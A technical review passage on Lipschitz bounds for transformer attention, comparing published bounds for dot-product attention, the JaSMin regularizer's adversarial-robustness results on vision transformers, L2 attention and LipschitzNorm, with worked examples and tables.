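This formula includes the largest value vector, so it depends on more than the weights, but it is still too small. For the tokens (0, 10, −10) it gives 1 + 10/2 = 6. Magarshak adds that a precise bound needs another factor of √n, but this raises the figure only to 9.7. The variance term alone is 66.7, so the bound fails even if only the query changes.

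Magarshak incorrectly bounds the derivative of the attention weights with respect to the query using ‖W_K‖. This derivative is proportional to the keys W_K xⱼ, which grow with the tokens. The correct expression therefore contains the square of the token size, with one factor from the keys and one from the values.

LAWS is designed for pre-norm transformers, where normalization bounds the tokens, so the attention layer has a finite Lipschitz constant. But normalized tokens with 768 features can have a norm of almost 28, so leaving out one factor of the norm can make the constant far too small. The system would then reuse stored answers at distances where their accuracy isn't guaranteed.

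### What stays finite

The theorem depends on tokens of unlimited size. Dot-product attention is smooth because it consists of products, exponentials and division by a positive sum, so it has a finite Lipschitz constant on every closed and bounded set of sequences of a fixed length. For example, if every token has norm at most R, the covariance matrix has norm at most R².

*A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that cross-attention, in which the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another, has a finite Lipschitz constant on bounded sets. It then treats self-attention as the case where both sequences are the same. Duplicating a sequence multiplies Euclidean distances by √2, so self-attention's constant is at most √2 times cross-attention's.

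Even with widely spread tokens, the layer is sensitive only in some places. In the example with r = 10, the derivative of the first output with respect to its own token is 67 when that token is at 0 and 0.009 when it is at 1. At 1, over 99.9% of its attention weight is on the token at 10, so the variance under its weights is close to zero. The derivative is large only when a token's attention is divided between others that are far apart. Kim and colleagues suggest that training may become unstable when some tokens are close to zero and others are large. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) studies local constants for these layers because no global one exists.

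The derivative of attention can also stay bounded when tokens have no size limit, if their distribution is fixed and has suitable tails. Suppose a query attends to infinitely many one-feature tokens drawn from a standard normal distribution, and each token x has the score λx. Weighting this distribution by e^{λx} moves its mean to λ but leaves its variance at 1. The output is the new mean, λ, so its derivative with respect to λ is 1 everywhere.

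*Measure Neural Mappings* (Baptista, Calvello and colleagues, 2026) uses a general version of this property, calling a distribution strongly sub-Gaussian with parameter a if every such reweighting gives a covariance matrix of norm at most a². The resulting bound on sensitivity to the query depends on the distribution, so it doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues. Spreading the tokens out by a factor of 10 multiplies a² by 100, and a global constant would have to cover every amount of spread.

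### Trying to invert an attention block

The fixed-point iteration x ← y − g(x) inverts residual blocks when the branch g is contractive, but it is not guaranteed to work for dot-product attention. Kim and colleagues tested it with g set to c times a dot-product attention layer, for c = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The layer had eight heads and random weights, and each input had 64 tokens with 64 features. To make the covariance term matter, they set one token to zero and drew the others from a uniform distribution. They computed the outputs for 128 such inputs, tried to invert them, and recorded the largest reconstruction error.

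The iteration failed to recover the inputs, and it also failed with weights from a trained one-layer language model. It succeeded with L2 attention, which scores tokens by the distance between them, when c was small enough.

The experiment shows that this inversion method fails, but the block may still have an inverse. In the three-token example, hold the other two tokens at 10 and −10 and let c = 0.5. If the first token is 0.01, the block's output for it is about 0.344. Starting from 0.344, the iteration gives about −4.48 and then 5.34, after which it alternates between −4.66 and 5.34 without converging. Yet the block's output for the first token rises steadily as that token increases, so only one value gives 0.344, and bisection would find it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not rule out an inverse.

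## Bounds for dot-product attention on bounded inputs

Normalization limits the length of the tokens that enter an attention layer, so the layer has a finite Lipschitz constant on the inputs it can receive. The constant depends on the number of tokens n, the largest token length R and the weight matrices. For 128 tokens of length 1, two published bounds on the same layer are 44 and 4.2 million, mainly because they depend on n differently.

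As before, A is W_QᵀW_K/√d, P is the matrix of attention weights, and X is the matrix whose rows are the tokens. V is the value matrix. Distances between sequences are Euclidean, with squares summed over all tokens, unless stated otherwise.

### The softmax Jacobian

Number one token's attention weights from largest to smallest, p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … ≥ pₙ. The Jacobian of softmax is

M = diag(p) − ppᵀ.

For any vector v, vᵀMv is the variance of a random variable that takes the value vᵢ with probability pᵢ. Since M is symmetric and variances are never negative, the spectral norm of M is the largest such variance over unit vectors v. A random variable with values between a and b has variance at most (b − a)²/4, and two coordinates of a unit vector differ by at most √2, so the norm is at most (√2)²/4 = 1/2. Equality holds for the weights p = (1/2, 1/2, 0, …) and the vector v = (1, −1, 0, …)/√2.

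Most attention weights are far from this worst case. In *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, Yudin, Gaponov and colleagues prove the sharper bound

‖M‖ ≤ p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂).

The proof looks at the eigenvector y for the largest eigenvalue λ. Its coordinates sum to zero, and with the right choice of sign only the first is positive. The first row of My = λy gives

λ = p₁(1 − Σⱼ pⱼyⱼ / y₁).

The sum is p₁y₁ plus some negative terms. The negative coordinates add up to −y₁ and each has weight at most p₂, so these terms lower the sum by at most p₂y₁. Substituting this gives the bound.

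| Attention weights | Bound | Exact norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.388 |
| 0.9, with 0.1 shared equally by 127 tokens | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 1/128 on each of 128 tokens | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 1 on a single token | 0 | 0 |

The bound is exact whenever all weights except the largest are equal. Yudin and colleagues also compared it with exact norms in a large pretrained vision transformer and found that they were close. A simpler bound, p₁ alone, gives 1 in the last row, where the true norm is 0.

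### Three bounds for n tokens

The loosest of the three bounds belongs to SpecFormer, a 2024 method for making vision transformers more robust. As Yudin and colleagues restate it, the Lipschitz constant within a distance δ of an input X is at most

n(n + 1) · (‖X‖_F + δ)² · (‖W_V‖‖W_Q‖‖W_K‖ + ‖W_V‖),

where ‖X‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. If the tokens have a fixed length, ‖X‖_F² is proportional to n, so the bound grows as n³.

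Castin and colleagues prove a bound that grows only as √n. They start from the Jacobian, whose three terms are an average of the changes in the tokens, a query term containing the covariance of the tokens, and a key term. We leave out the value matrix for now and let the whole input change by a total length of 1.

1. The average moves each output by at most 1. Over n outputs, the total length is at most √n.
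2. The covariance has norm at most R², so the query term moves output i by at most ‖A‖R² times the change in token i. The total over all outputs is at most ‖A‖R².
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the key term moves each output by at most ‖A‖R², and all outputs together by at most √n·‖A‖R².

Their published theorem is that, for tokens of length at most R,

Lip(f) ≤ √3 ‖V‖ (‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n)^½.

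The printed proof gives a smaller bound, with n + 1 in place of 4n + 1. It combines the three terms through the inequality (a + b + c)² ≤ 3(a² + b² + c²), which is where the factor √3 comes from. Adding the three lengths directly is better still:

Lip(f) ≤ ‖V‖ (√n + ‖A‖R²(√n + 1)).

Yudin and colleagues instead use the attention weights at a particular input. They prove

‖J(X)‖ ≤ ‖V‖ (‖P‖ + 2‖A‖‖X‖² · maxᵢ ‖Mᵢ‖),

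where Mᵢ is the softmax Jacobian for token i and all norms are spectral. This bounds the Jacobian at one input only. A certificate needs the largest value over every input that an attacker could reach, and the weights change along the way. For a bound that depends only on R and n, they rearrange the proof and obtain √n·‖V‖(1 + 2‖A‖R²).

The table compares the bounds for n = 128 when all the matrices, including A, have norm 1. The SpecFormer row takes δ = 0.

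| Bound | R = 1 | R = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| SpecFormer | 4.2 million | 420 million |
| Castin and colleagues, as stated | 44 | 3,923 |
| Castin and colleagues, as proved | 28 | 1,967 |
| Yudin and colleagues, using only R and n | 34 | 2,274 |
| The three lengths added directly | 24 | 1,243 |

The bound that uses the actual attention weights varies with the input. For R = 1, it is 3 if all 128 tokens are identical (the true value is 1), and 1.04 if they are all perpendicular and A is the identity. It never exceeds 17 for 128 tokens, because the scores lie between −1 and 1 and no attention weight can exceed 5.5%.

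For tokens with larger norms, the same bound can be much worse than the others. Suppose A = V = 1 and there are 128 one-feature tokens, two at 10 and 126 at −10. Each token at 10 divides its attention equally between the two tokens at 10, so its softmax Jacobian has the maximum norm of 1/2. Since ‖X‖² is 12,800, the bound is 12,801. But the true norm of the Jacobian is about 1, because the two tokens that share the attention have the same value and shifting weight between them doesn't change the output. The bound is loose because it takes the norms of X and Mᵢ separately.

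Separating them also weakens Yudin and colleagues' explanation for robustness, that attention has a small local constant when its weights are close to uniform. The proof that no global constant exists contains a counterexample, a token with a zero query. Its weights are exactly uniform, so ‖Mᵢ‖ is only 1/n, but its covariance can be close to R², the largest value possible for tokens of this length.

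Castin and colleagues replace ‖A‖R² with ρr, where r is the largest distance between two tokens and ρ is the greatest length of a token after multiplication by A or its transpose. This gives a smaller bound when the tokens are long but close together. For 128 tokens of length 10 that all lie within 0.1 of one another, with ‖A‖ = 1, the bound falls from 3,923 to 28.

### Is the growth real?

The factor √n comes from many tokens attending to the same one. If 127 outputs all copy one token, moving that token by 1 moves the outputs by a total length of √127, or about 11. Castin and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. For V equal to the identity, the Lipschitz constant on tokens of length at most R is at least

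√(n − 1) / (1 + (n − 1)e^{−2γR²}),

where γ depends on the eigenvalues of A. It is the larger of −γ_min and γ_max/8, with γ_min and γ_max the smallest and largest real eigenvalues. As long as n is at most 1 + e^{2γR²}, the lower bound is at least √(n − 1)/2, so no general bound can grow more slowly than √n in this range.

The factor R² can also occur together with √n. Suppose tokens have two features, and let the score be the first feature of the querying token times the second feature of the token it attends to. Then ‖A‖ = 1. Place 127 tokens at (10, 0) and one at (−9.99, 0.48). Each of the 127 tokens has a score of about 4.84 for the single token, which therefore receives half of their attention. Raising the single token's second feature by 0.001 raises these scores by 0.01 and moves each of the 127 outputs by about 0.05. The total movement is about √127 × 0.05 ≈ 0.56, so the Lipschitz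 constant is at least 560, compared with an upper bound of 1,243.

Castin and colleagues prove that, for almost every sequence, multiplying all tokens by a large enough factor brings the local constant down to about ‖V‖√n or less, with no factor R². Each token then puts nearly all its weight on one other token, so the covariance disappears. The required factor depends on the sequence, so this result doesn't give a bound for all tokens of a given length.

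Castin and colleagues measured local Lipschitz constants in BERT and GPT-2, two early language models with 12 attention layers and 768 features per token. They cut *Alice in Wonderland* and a set of news articles into sequences of 2 to 100 tokens, ran each sequence through the model, and recorded the inputs to a chosen attention layer. They then estimated the norm of that layer's Jacobian by power iteration, which doesn't require writing out the full matrix.

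In pretrained BERT, with and without a causal mask, the constant grew roughly as n^¼, which is a factor of 2.7 from 2 tokens to 100, compared with 7.1 for √n. A randomly initialised GPT-2 showed the same growth. In the pretrained GPT-2, growth could be faster than √n. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem holds R fixed and the typical token norm in that model changed with sequence length. Castin and colleagues attribute this change to the model's trained position vectors. So n^¼ isn't a general law for text. Results for sequences of up to 100 tokens are also weak evidence about current models that read many thousands.

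They also built inputs with the worst-case growth. Gradient ascent on the local constant failed, so they used the lower-bound proof as a guide and placed one token along an eigenvector of A and the other n − 1 at a single different point on the same line. In BERT, tokens about as long as those found on real text were enough to produce √n growth. The random GPT-2 needed a length of 100, compared with 27.7 on text.

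### Very long sequences

For a fixed R, the Lipschitz constant stays bounded as the number of tokens n grows. Every score lies between −S and S, where S = ‖A‖R², so no attention weight can exceed e^{2S}/n. When n is much larger than e^{2S}, each token has only a small effect on each output.

Castin and colleagues treat this case by replacing the sequence with a probability distribution over token vectors, so that n drops out. Distances between distributions measure how far one must move probability mass to turn one into the other. Using calculations by Geshkovski and colleagues (2023), they obtain a bound that holds for every n:

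Lip(f) ≤ ‖V‖ (1 + 3S) e^{2S}.

The three-term argument gives a smaller bound. Since each weight is at most e^{2S}/n, the attention that one token receives from all n tokens adds up to at most e^{2S}. This total can replace n in the average and key terms, so √n becomes e^S:

Lip(f) ≤ ‖V‖ (e^S(1 + S) + S).

The exponential can't be removed. Let A = −1 and V = 1, and place one token at R and n − 1 tokens at −R, with n − 1 = e^{2S}. Each token at −R gives half of its attention to the single token at R. Moving that single token by a small amount moves each of the other e^{2S} outputs by ½(1 + S) times as much, so the constant is at least ½(1 + S)e^S, about half of the upper bound. Castin and colleagues use the same arrangement to prove that exponential growth in R² is unavoidable.

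Which bound is useful depends on S. For S = 1, the two bounds that do not depend on n are 29.6 and 6.4. Both are already smaller at 128 tokens than the published √n bound, which gives 44 and is at least 6.8 times too large. The true worst case for 128 such tokens is at least 3, since A = −1 with 8 tokens at 1 and 120 at −1 reaches that value.

For S = 100, the two bounds are about 2 × 10⁸⁹ and 3 × 10⁴⁵, and the √n bound is far tighter at any practical sequence length. Trained models are in this second range. Castin and colleagues found that γR² was typically between 100 and 1,000 in pretrained BERT and GPT-2. Even at 100, the bounds allow √n growth up to about 10⁸⁷ tokens.

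A bound that does not depend on n can still be useful for theory. In *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) use one to study what a fixed transformer can learn from text or trained vectors placed before its input. They prove that the transformer can retain only a limited amount of information, however long the prompt is. A bound that grew with √n could not rule out unlimited memory by the same argument.

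For transformers with RMSNorm, Castin and colleagues suggest absorbing the trained scales into the attention matrices and applying the bounds with R = 1. This moves the scale from the tokens to the matrices, so S stays the same. The resulting bounds cover only the attention layer, so a combined bound must also include the normalization's factor, which is large for tokens close to zero.

### Masks, heads, biases and gates

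The √n argument still holds with a causal mask, because every output is a weighted average. Castin and colleagues state the masked bound with n + 1. The worst-case growth rate is also the same, since all later tokens can attend to the first one.

Their bound for very long masked sequences has an error. It gives the same constant, ‖V‖(1 + 3S)e^{2S}, as for attention without a mask. When A = 0 and V = 1, each output is the average of the current token and all earlier ones. For two tokens, the outputs are x₁ and (x₁ + x₂)/2. Moving x₁ by 1 moves the first output by 1 and the second by 1/2, a combined Euclidean distance of about 1.12, but the formula gives a bound of 1. The proof compares two inputs only at the current position, although the output also depends on all earlier positions.

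A bound independent of n does exist. By Hardy's inequality, taking running averages has a constant below 2 for any number of tokens. Each masked weight is at most e^{2S} times the corresponding weight in a plain average, and the three terms then add up to at most

‖V‖ (2e^{2S}(1 + 2S) + S).

In practice, attention layers also have several heads. Castin and colleagues add up the heads' constants, each multiplied by the norm of its part of the output matrix. The rule for stacked outputs suggests using the root of the sum of squares instead, which is often smaller. Yudin and colleagues derive this form before relaxing it to a sum. For 12 heads with the same constant L and an orthogonal output matrix, the sum is 12L, while the root of the sum of squares is about 3.5L.

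Biases need only small changes. A bias on the keys adds the same number to all of a token's scores, so softmax cancels it. A bias on the queries increases the key term, because the query can be longer than ‖W_Q‖R. Yudin and colleagues append a constant feature of 1 to every token, which turns each bias into an extra column of its weight matrix.

Some recent models multiply each head's output by a gate between 0 and c that depends on the token. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (2026) bounds this design with the product rule. If the stacked heads have constant L and each token's stacked output has length at most B, the gated layer has constant at most

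c‖W_O‖ (L + (B/4)·w),

where w is the length of the longest row of the gate's weight matrix. The gate reads a normalized token, and the formula requires that normalization to have a constant of at most 1. With L = 24 and B = w = c = ‖W_O‖ = 1, the bound is 24.25. Making the gate depend on the input therefore adds little to the bound here. A gate that is usually almost closed doesn't lower it either, because the bound has to allow for a fully open gate.

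Other work from 2026 relies on the older estimates for ordinary dot-product attention. The review by Luo and colleagues gives a SpecFormer-type bound and the √n bound as the local results, and *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* cites Castin and colleagues for sharper constants than its own.

### Measuring the token that changes most

The √n comes from adding up the movements of all n outputs. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, avoid it by measuring a change in a sequence by its most-changed token. They measure each token by its root mean square, or RMS, which is its Euclidean length divided by √d. A theorem they take from Large and colleagues (2024) concerns attention of the form

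softmax(QKᵀ/d)V,

where the rows of Q, K and V are now the queries, keys and values themselves. If all of these have an RMS of at most 1, the layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

Let the queries, keys and values change by at most a, b and c in RMS. An inner product divided by d is at most the product of the two RMS values, so each score changes by at most a + b, up to second-order terms. The changes in the values move each output by at most c, because an average moves no farther than the value that changes most. The changes in the weights move the output by the covariance between the values and the score changes, which is at most 1 × (a + b). The total change is therefore at most a + b + c, regardless of the number of tokens.

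The constant of 1 is therefore relative to the sum of the changes in the queries, keys and values. In self-attention, all three are computed from the same tokens, so a change to one token can count three times. Newhouse and colleagues multiply the layer's output by 1/3 to compensate.

Dividing by the usual √d instead of d would make the scores √d times as sensitive, and the bound would become c + √d(a + b). With d = 64, changes in queries and keys would count eight times as much. The original transformer divides by √d because the inner product of two random vectors typically has size √d, but a worst-case bound must also cover queries and keys that point the same way, whose inner product can be as large as d.

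The same argument works for ordinary dot-product attention with Euclidean token lengths. If no token changes by more than δ, then for small δ no output changes by more than

‖V‖ (1 + 2‖A‖R²) δ.

For the matrices in the table, this bound is 3δ when R = 1 and 201δ when R = 10. It holds for any n and with a causal mask. Converting it to the Euclidean norm for whole sequences multiplies it by √n, which gives exactly the bound by Yudin and colleagues that uses only R and n.

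The better norm depends on the attack. If an attacker may alter every patch of an image slightly, the limit on each token describes the attack directly. If the attacker has a total Euclidean budget for the whole image, converting that budget to a limit per token allows every patch to change by the full budget at once, which can greatly overstate the attack.

### A regularizer based on attention weights

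Yudin and colleagues turned their softmax bound into a training penalty called JaSMin (Jacobian softmax norm minimization). The penalty uses gₖ = pₖ(1 − pₖ + pₖ₊₁), where pₖ is the k-th largest softmax weight. The simplest version adds log g₁ to the loss for every head in every layer, taking either the maximum or the average over tokens.

Penalizing g₁ pushes attention either to spread out or to concentrate on one token. If g₁ is at most 0.09, for example, the largest weight is either below 0.1 or above 0.9. A second version of the penalty uses the logarithm of g₁/gₖ, which favours spreading attention evenly over at least k tokens. Since gₖ can't exceed 1/k, the softmax Jacobian's norm is below r/k if the ratio is at most r.

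They tested JaSMin by fine-tuning an ImageNet-pretrained vision transformer for 40 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 2/255 or 4/255. PGD takes four gradient steps here to find an adversarial image, while AutoAttack is a stronger combination of attacks. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-100. Its SpecFormer row uses the setting with the best PGD accuracy in their search, and both JaSMin rows use k = 10.

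| Method | No attack | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularizer | 90.9% | 26.9% | 12.9% | 2.1% |
| SpecFormer | 90.9% | 29.4% | 14.3% | 2.4% |
| JaSMin, weak penalty | 90.9% | 30.0% | 15.4% | 2.5% |
| JaSMin, strong penalty | 89.1% | 33.5% | 19.6% | 3.7% |

With the weak penalty, JaSMin kept its ordinary accuracy and did about one point better than SpecFormer under PGD. The strong penalty gained more but lowered ordinary accuracy by almost two points. On CIFAR-10, the weak penalty raised PGD accuracy at 2/255 from 45.5% to 51.6%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 98.6% to 98.2%. SpecFormer's strongest setting reached 49.9% under the same PGD attack and beat JaSMin with the weak penalty under AutoAttack, 4.4% to 2.8%. Yudin and colleagues report that SpecFormer setting only in their appendix, so their main comparison makes JaSMin's lead look larger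 than it was.

JaSMin also reduced the measured norm of the whole network's Jacobian on test images, whereas SpecFormer hardly changed it, and JaSMin visibly flattened the attention maps. This supports the idea that the attention weights affect sensitivity. The defence is weak, because no setting on either dataset kept more than about 5% accuracy under AutoAttack. JaSMin also provides no certificate, because it penalizes the attention weights on the training images and an attacker can perturb an image so that these weights change.

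## Attention variants with a global Lipschitz constant

The bounds for dot-product attention depend on the token length R, so they apply only if an earlier layer limits R. Several researchers have instead changed the attention formula to get a finite Lipschitz constant for tokens of any length. The best-studied replacement is L2 attention, which Kim and colleagues proposed in the same paper where they proved that dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant.

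### Scoring tokens by distance

L2 attention scores token j for token i by the negative squared distance between the query and the key:

sᵢⱼ = −‖W_Q xᵢ − W_K xⱼ‖²/√d.

Softmax then turns the scores into weights as before. Expanding the square gives (−‖qᵢ‖² + 2qᵢ·kⱼ − ‖kⱼ‖²)/√d. The first term is the same for every j, so it cancels in the softmax. L2 attention is therefore dot-product attention with doubled scores and a penalty on keys with large norms. Software can compute it with the same matrix multiplications. In tests by Kim and colleagues, one training epoch of a five-layer model took 108 seconds with L2 attention and 110 seconds with dot-product attention.

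Dot-product attention has unbounded derivatives because the covariance of the tokens under its weights can be arbitrarily large. In L2 attention, a token at distance z gets a weight proportional to e^{−z²}, so its contribution to the variance scales as z²e^{−z²}, which is small for distant tokens. The table shows this for the earlier example with tokens (0, r, −r) and all matrices equal to 1, using derivatives of the first output with respect to the first token.

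| r | L2 weight on the token at r | Derivative, dot-product | Derivative, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 1 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 3 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.00012 | 6.3 | 1.004 |
| 10 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 67 | 1 |

### The key lemma

Assume that W_Q = W_K, and write yᵢ = W_Q xᵢ/d^¼, so that the score is −‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖². The lemma of Kim and colleagues bounds the average squared distance from a token to the tokens it attends to:

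Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ ‖yⱼ − yᵢ‖² ≤ c, where c·e^{c+1} = n − 1.

They prove it by setting partial derivatives to zero, but there is a shorter argument. Let uⱼ = ‖yⱼ − yᵢ‖². Token i is at distance 0 from itself, so its own weight before normalization is e⁰ = 1, and the left side equals

Σ uⱼe^{−uⱼ} / (1 + Σ e^{−uⱼ}),

with both sums over the other n − 1 tokens. This fraction is at most c exactly when

Σ (uⱼ − c)e^{−uⱼ} ≤ c.

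The function (u − c)e^{−u} is largest at u = c + 1, where it equals e^{−(c+1)}. The sum is therefore at most (n − 1)e^{−(c+1)}, which equals c by the definition of c. Equality holds when every other token is at squared distance c + 1.

The bound c grows slowly with the number of tokens n. It is 0.28 for 2 tokens, 2.6 for 100, 4.4 for 1,000 and about 10.5 for a million, and it is at most ln n for n ≥ 3. The total variance of the yⱼ under token i's weights is also at most c, because the average squared distance is smallest when measured from the mean.

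### From the lemma to a Lipschitz bound

L2 attention multiplies each weighted average by an extra matrix, A = W_QᵀW_Q/√d, before applying the value matrix. Suppose no token changes by more than a small δ in Euclidean norm. Each output of a head without its value matrix then changes in two ways.

1. The average itself moves by at most δ, and A turns this into at most ‖A‖δ.
2. The weights change because the scores do. Each score changes by at most 2‖yⱼ − yᵢ‖ · 2√‖A‖·δ, since both tokens can move. The resulting shift in the output is at most 4‖A‖δ times the weighted average of ‖yⱼ − ȳᵢ‖‖yⱼ − yᵢ‖, where ȳᵢ is the weighted mean of the yⱼ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the lemma, this average is at most c.

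Each output therefore moves by at most (4c + 1)‖A‖δ. In the Euclidean norm for whole sequences, n outputs give the bound √n·(4c + 1)‖A‖, which grows as √n·log n. In the maximum norm, Kim and colleagues obtain

(4c + 1/√d) ‖W_Q‖∞ ‖W_Qᵀ‖∞,

which grows only as log n. For 128 tokens and ‖A‖ = 1, the Euclidean bound is 139. Bounding the query and key changes separately, as for dot-product attention, reduces it to ((2c + 1)√n + 2c)‖A‖, or 81.

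With several heads, the Euclidean bound becomes

√n (4c + 1) ‖W_O‖ √(Σ ‖A_h‖²‖W_{V,h}‖²),

where the sum runs over the heads h. Since ‖A_h‖ is ‖W_{Q,h}‖²/√d, the root contains the fourth power of ‖W_{Q,h}‖. The printed theorem has only the second power, although the proof gives the fourth. A single token shows that the printed version is wrong. With n = 1, c is 0 and the layer is linear. If d = 1, W_Q = 10 and the other matrices are 1, the layer multiplies the token by 100, but the printed bound is 10.

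### Two conditions that are easy to miss

**The query and key matrices must be equal.** If they differ, a token's query can be far from its own key and no farther from a distant token's key. For example, with W_Q = 2, W_K = 1 and two one-feature tokens at r and 3r, the first token's query is 2r. This is equally far from the keys r and 3r, so both tokens get an attention weight of ½. The derivative of the first token's weighted average with respect to that token is 3r² + ½, or 300.5 for r = 10. Kim and colleagues prove that the layer has no global Lipschitz constant whenever W_K has full rank and differs from W_Q.

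The proof also requires each token to attend to itself, because the 1 in the denominator comes from the token's own weight. A causal mask satisfies this requirement, and Kim and colleagues show that n can then be the number of tokens the mask leaves visible. Cross-attention generally doesn't satisfy it, because the keys come from a different sequence. For example, with a query at 0 and keys at r and −r, the derivative is 2r², even with equal matrices.

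**The output needs the extra factor A.** The lemma limits distances between the yⱼ, but tokens can be arbitrarily far apart in directions that W_Q maps to zero. Suppose W_Q keeps only the first of two features, and the tokens are (0, 0) and (1, r). The first token's attention weight on the second is 27% for any r. If the first token's first feature increases slightly, the second feature of its attention-weighted average changes by about 0.39r times as much, so the derivative is 39 when r = 100. Here A = diag(1, 0), so multiplying by A removes the second feature from the output.

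Kim and colleagues expect this factor to do little harm because a free value matrix follows it, but the value matrix can't restore features that A has removed. A head can therefore pass on only the features it uses to compare tokens, whereas an ordinary head can match tokens on one feature and copy another. With several heads, d is smaller than D, so every head discards some features.

### How tight is the logarithm?

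Kim and colleagues tested the maximum-norm bound on one-feature tokens with all matrices equal to 1. For sequences of 100 to 1,000 tokens, they used gradient ascent from 50 starting points to find inputs with a large Jacobian norm. The largest norms they found grew with log n at about the same rate as the bound, but stayed below it. Kim and colleagues suggested that either the search had missed the worst inputs or the constant multiplying the logarithm in the bound was too large.

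The equality case of the lemma settles this for one-feature tokens. Put one token at 0 and split the others evenly between √(c + 1) and −√(c + 1). Summing the absolute derivatives of the first output gives

4c − 1 + 2/(1 + c),

which is less than 2 below the upper bound of 4c + 1. For 1,001 tokens, the two values are 17.1 and 18.7, so the constant 4 can't be improved. The output moves this much when the token at 0 moves one way and all the others move the other way by the same amount.

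The Euclidean bound may be much looser. In the same kind of search, the norm seemed to grow like log n instead of √n·log n, but the results varied widely between starting points. Kim and colleagues left open whether the factor √n is necessary.

### Language modelling with L2 attention

The main experiment trained small transformers to predict the next character in the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. One version used L2 attention with equal query and key matrices. A second, contractive version also divided each attention layer by its maximum-norm bound, which makes the layer's Lipschitz constant at most 1. Multiplying the layer by a positive number below 1 then makes it a contraction, so the residual block around it is invertible.

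The table gives the best test loss (negative log-likelihood, lower is better) when all models trained with a fixed learning rate.

| Layers | Dot-product | L2 | Contractive L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.061 | 1.168 | 1.246 |
| 6 | 1.021 | 1.023 | 1.103 |
| 8 | 1.017 | 1.024 | 1.079 |
| 10 | 1.025 | 1.019 | 1.072 |
| 12 | failed | 1.008 | 1.060 |
| 16 | failed | 1.027 | 1.029 |
| 18 | failed | 1.034 | 1.031 |

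Dot-product attention failed to train beyond 10 layers, while L2 attention and its contractive version both trained stably at 18 layers, the deepest model that fit on one GPU. The three had similar best losses of 1.017 for dot-product attention, 1.008 for L2 attention and 1.029 for the contractive version.

With a tuned learning-rate schedule, L2 attention with separate query and key matrices matched dot-product attention, and making the matrices equal lowered accuracy slightly. Doubling the width of the shared matrix restored the original number of parameters but not the accuracy, so the drop seems to come more from forcing the matrices to be equal than from having fewer parameters.

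The contractive version needed more layers to reach a similar loss, perhaps because the divisor is so large. Sequences had up to 288 characters, for which c is about 3.4, and d was 64. If all tokens in a sequence of that length are equal, the layer is a linear map, and the bound is at least 4c√d + 1 ≈ 111 times that map's norm. After the division, the attention branch shrinks a change shared by all tokens to at most 1/111 of its size.

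### Rescaling the scores

Normalizing dot-product scores is another way, besides L2 attention, to train deeper attention models. Dasoulas, Scaman and Virmaux (2021), in *Lipschitz Normalization for Self-Attention Layers with Application to Graph Neural Networks*, keep the dot product and divide the scores by a number computed from the input. They note that GPT-3, a 2020 language model, had up to 96 layers, so the failure at 12 layers in the Penn Treebank experiment isn't a general limit on dot-product attention. But attention networks for graphs, where each node attends to its neighbours, had stayed shallow because their gradients exploded.

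For a transformer with queries qᵢ, keys kⱼ and values vⱼ, their method, LipschitzNorm, uses the scores

qᵢ·kⱼ / max(uv, uw, vw).

Here u is the Frobenius norm of the query matrix, v is the length of the longest key and w is the length of the longest value. Unlike a fixed divisor, this one grows with the lengths of the tokens, which keeps the scores bounded. If every token doubles in length, the scores stay the same and the output doubles, so the Jacobian doesn't change. For the tokens (0, r, −r), the derivative that grew as r² is now 0.80 for every r.

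The general theorem assumes that all scores lie between −α and α and sets two further conditions, which limit how fast the scores and the divisor can change. For m outputs and n inputs, the Euclidean Lipschitz constant is then at most

e^α √(m/n) + α√8.

The first term bounds the effect of changing the tokens while the attention weights stay fixed. It contains √(m/n) because no attention weight can exceed e^{2α}/n. The second term bounds the effect of changes in the attention weights. With m = n and α = 1, the bound is 5.5 for any sequence length.

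The cap on the weights also limits how strongly attention can focus on one token. For α = 1, a token can give at most about 7% of its attention to any one of 100 tokens, but up to 65% to one of five. The method therefore suits graphs whose nodes have few neighbours. The abstract reports substantial improvements for graph networks with 10 to 30 layers.

The transformer version is much more restrictive. If all n queries have the same norm, each has norm u/√n, so the scores lie between −1/√n and 1/√n. With 100 tokens, the largest weight is then at most 1.22 times the smallest, and the layer computes almost a plain average. A single key or value with a very large norm also increases the divisor for the whole sequence, which makes every token's attention weights more uniform. In a causal language model, the divisor would have to exclude later tokens, or they would influence earlier outputs.

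### Invertible attention in flow models

Flow models are generative models built from invertible networks. *Attentive Contractive Flow with Lipschitz Constrained Self-Attention* (Mukherjee, Patro and Namboodiri, 2021) added attention to three flow models built from contractive residual blocks. The table shows the results in bits per dimension, the average number of bits needed to encode one colour value (lower is better).

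| Flow model | Dataset | No attention | L2 attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invertible ResNet | MNIST | 1.05 | 0.87 |
| Invertible ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 3.45 | 3.40 |
| Residual Flow | MNIST | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Residual Flow | CIFAR-10 | 3.28 | 3.34 |
| Residual Flow | ImageNet, 32×32 | 4.01 | 3.86 |
| Invertible DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | 3.25 | 3.14 |

L2 attention helped in every row except Residual Flow on CIFAR-10. With LipschitzNorm, Residual Flow improved to 3.05 on CIFAR-10 but worsened to 1.14 on MNIST. On a 32×32 image, which has 1,024 positions, LipschitzNorm's attention weights differ by only about 6% when the queries have similar lengths, so selective attention seems unlikely to explain the CIFAR-10 gain.

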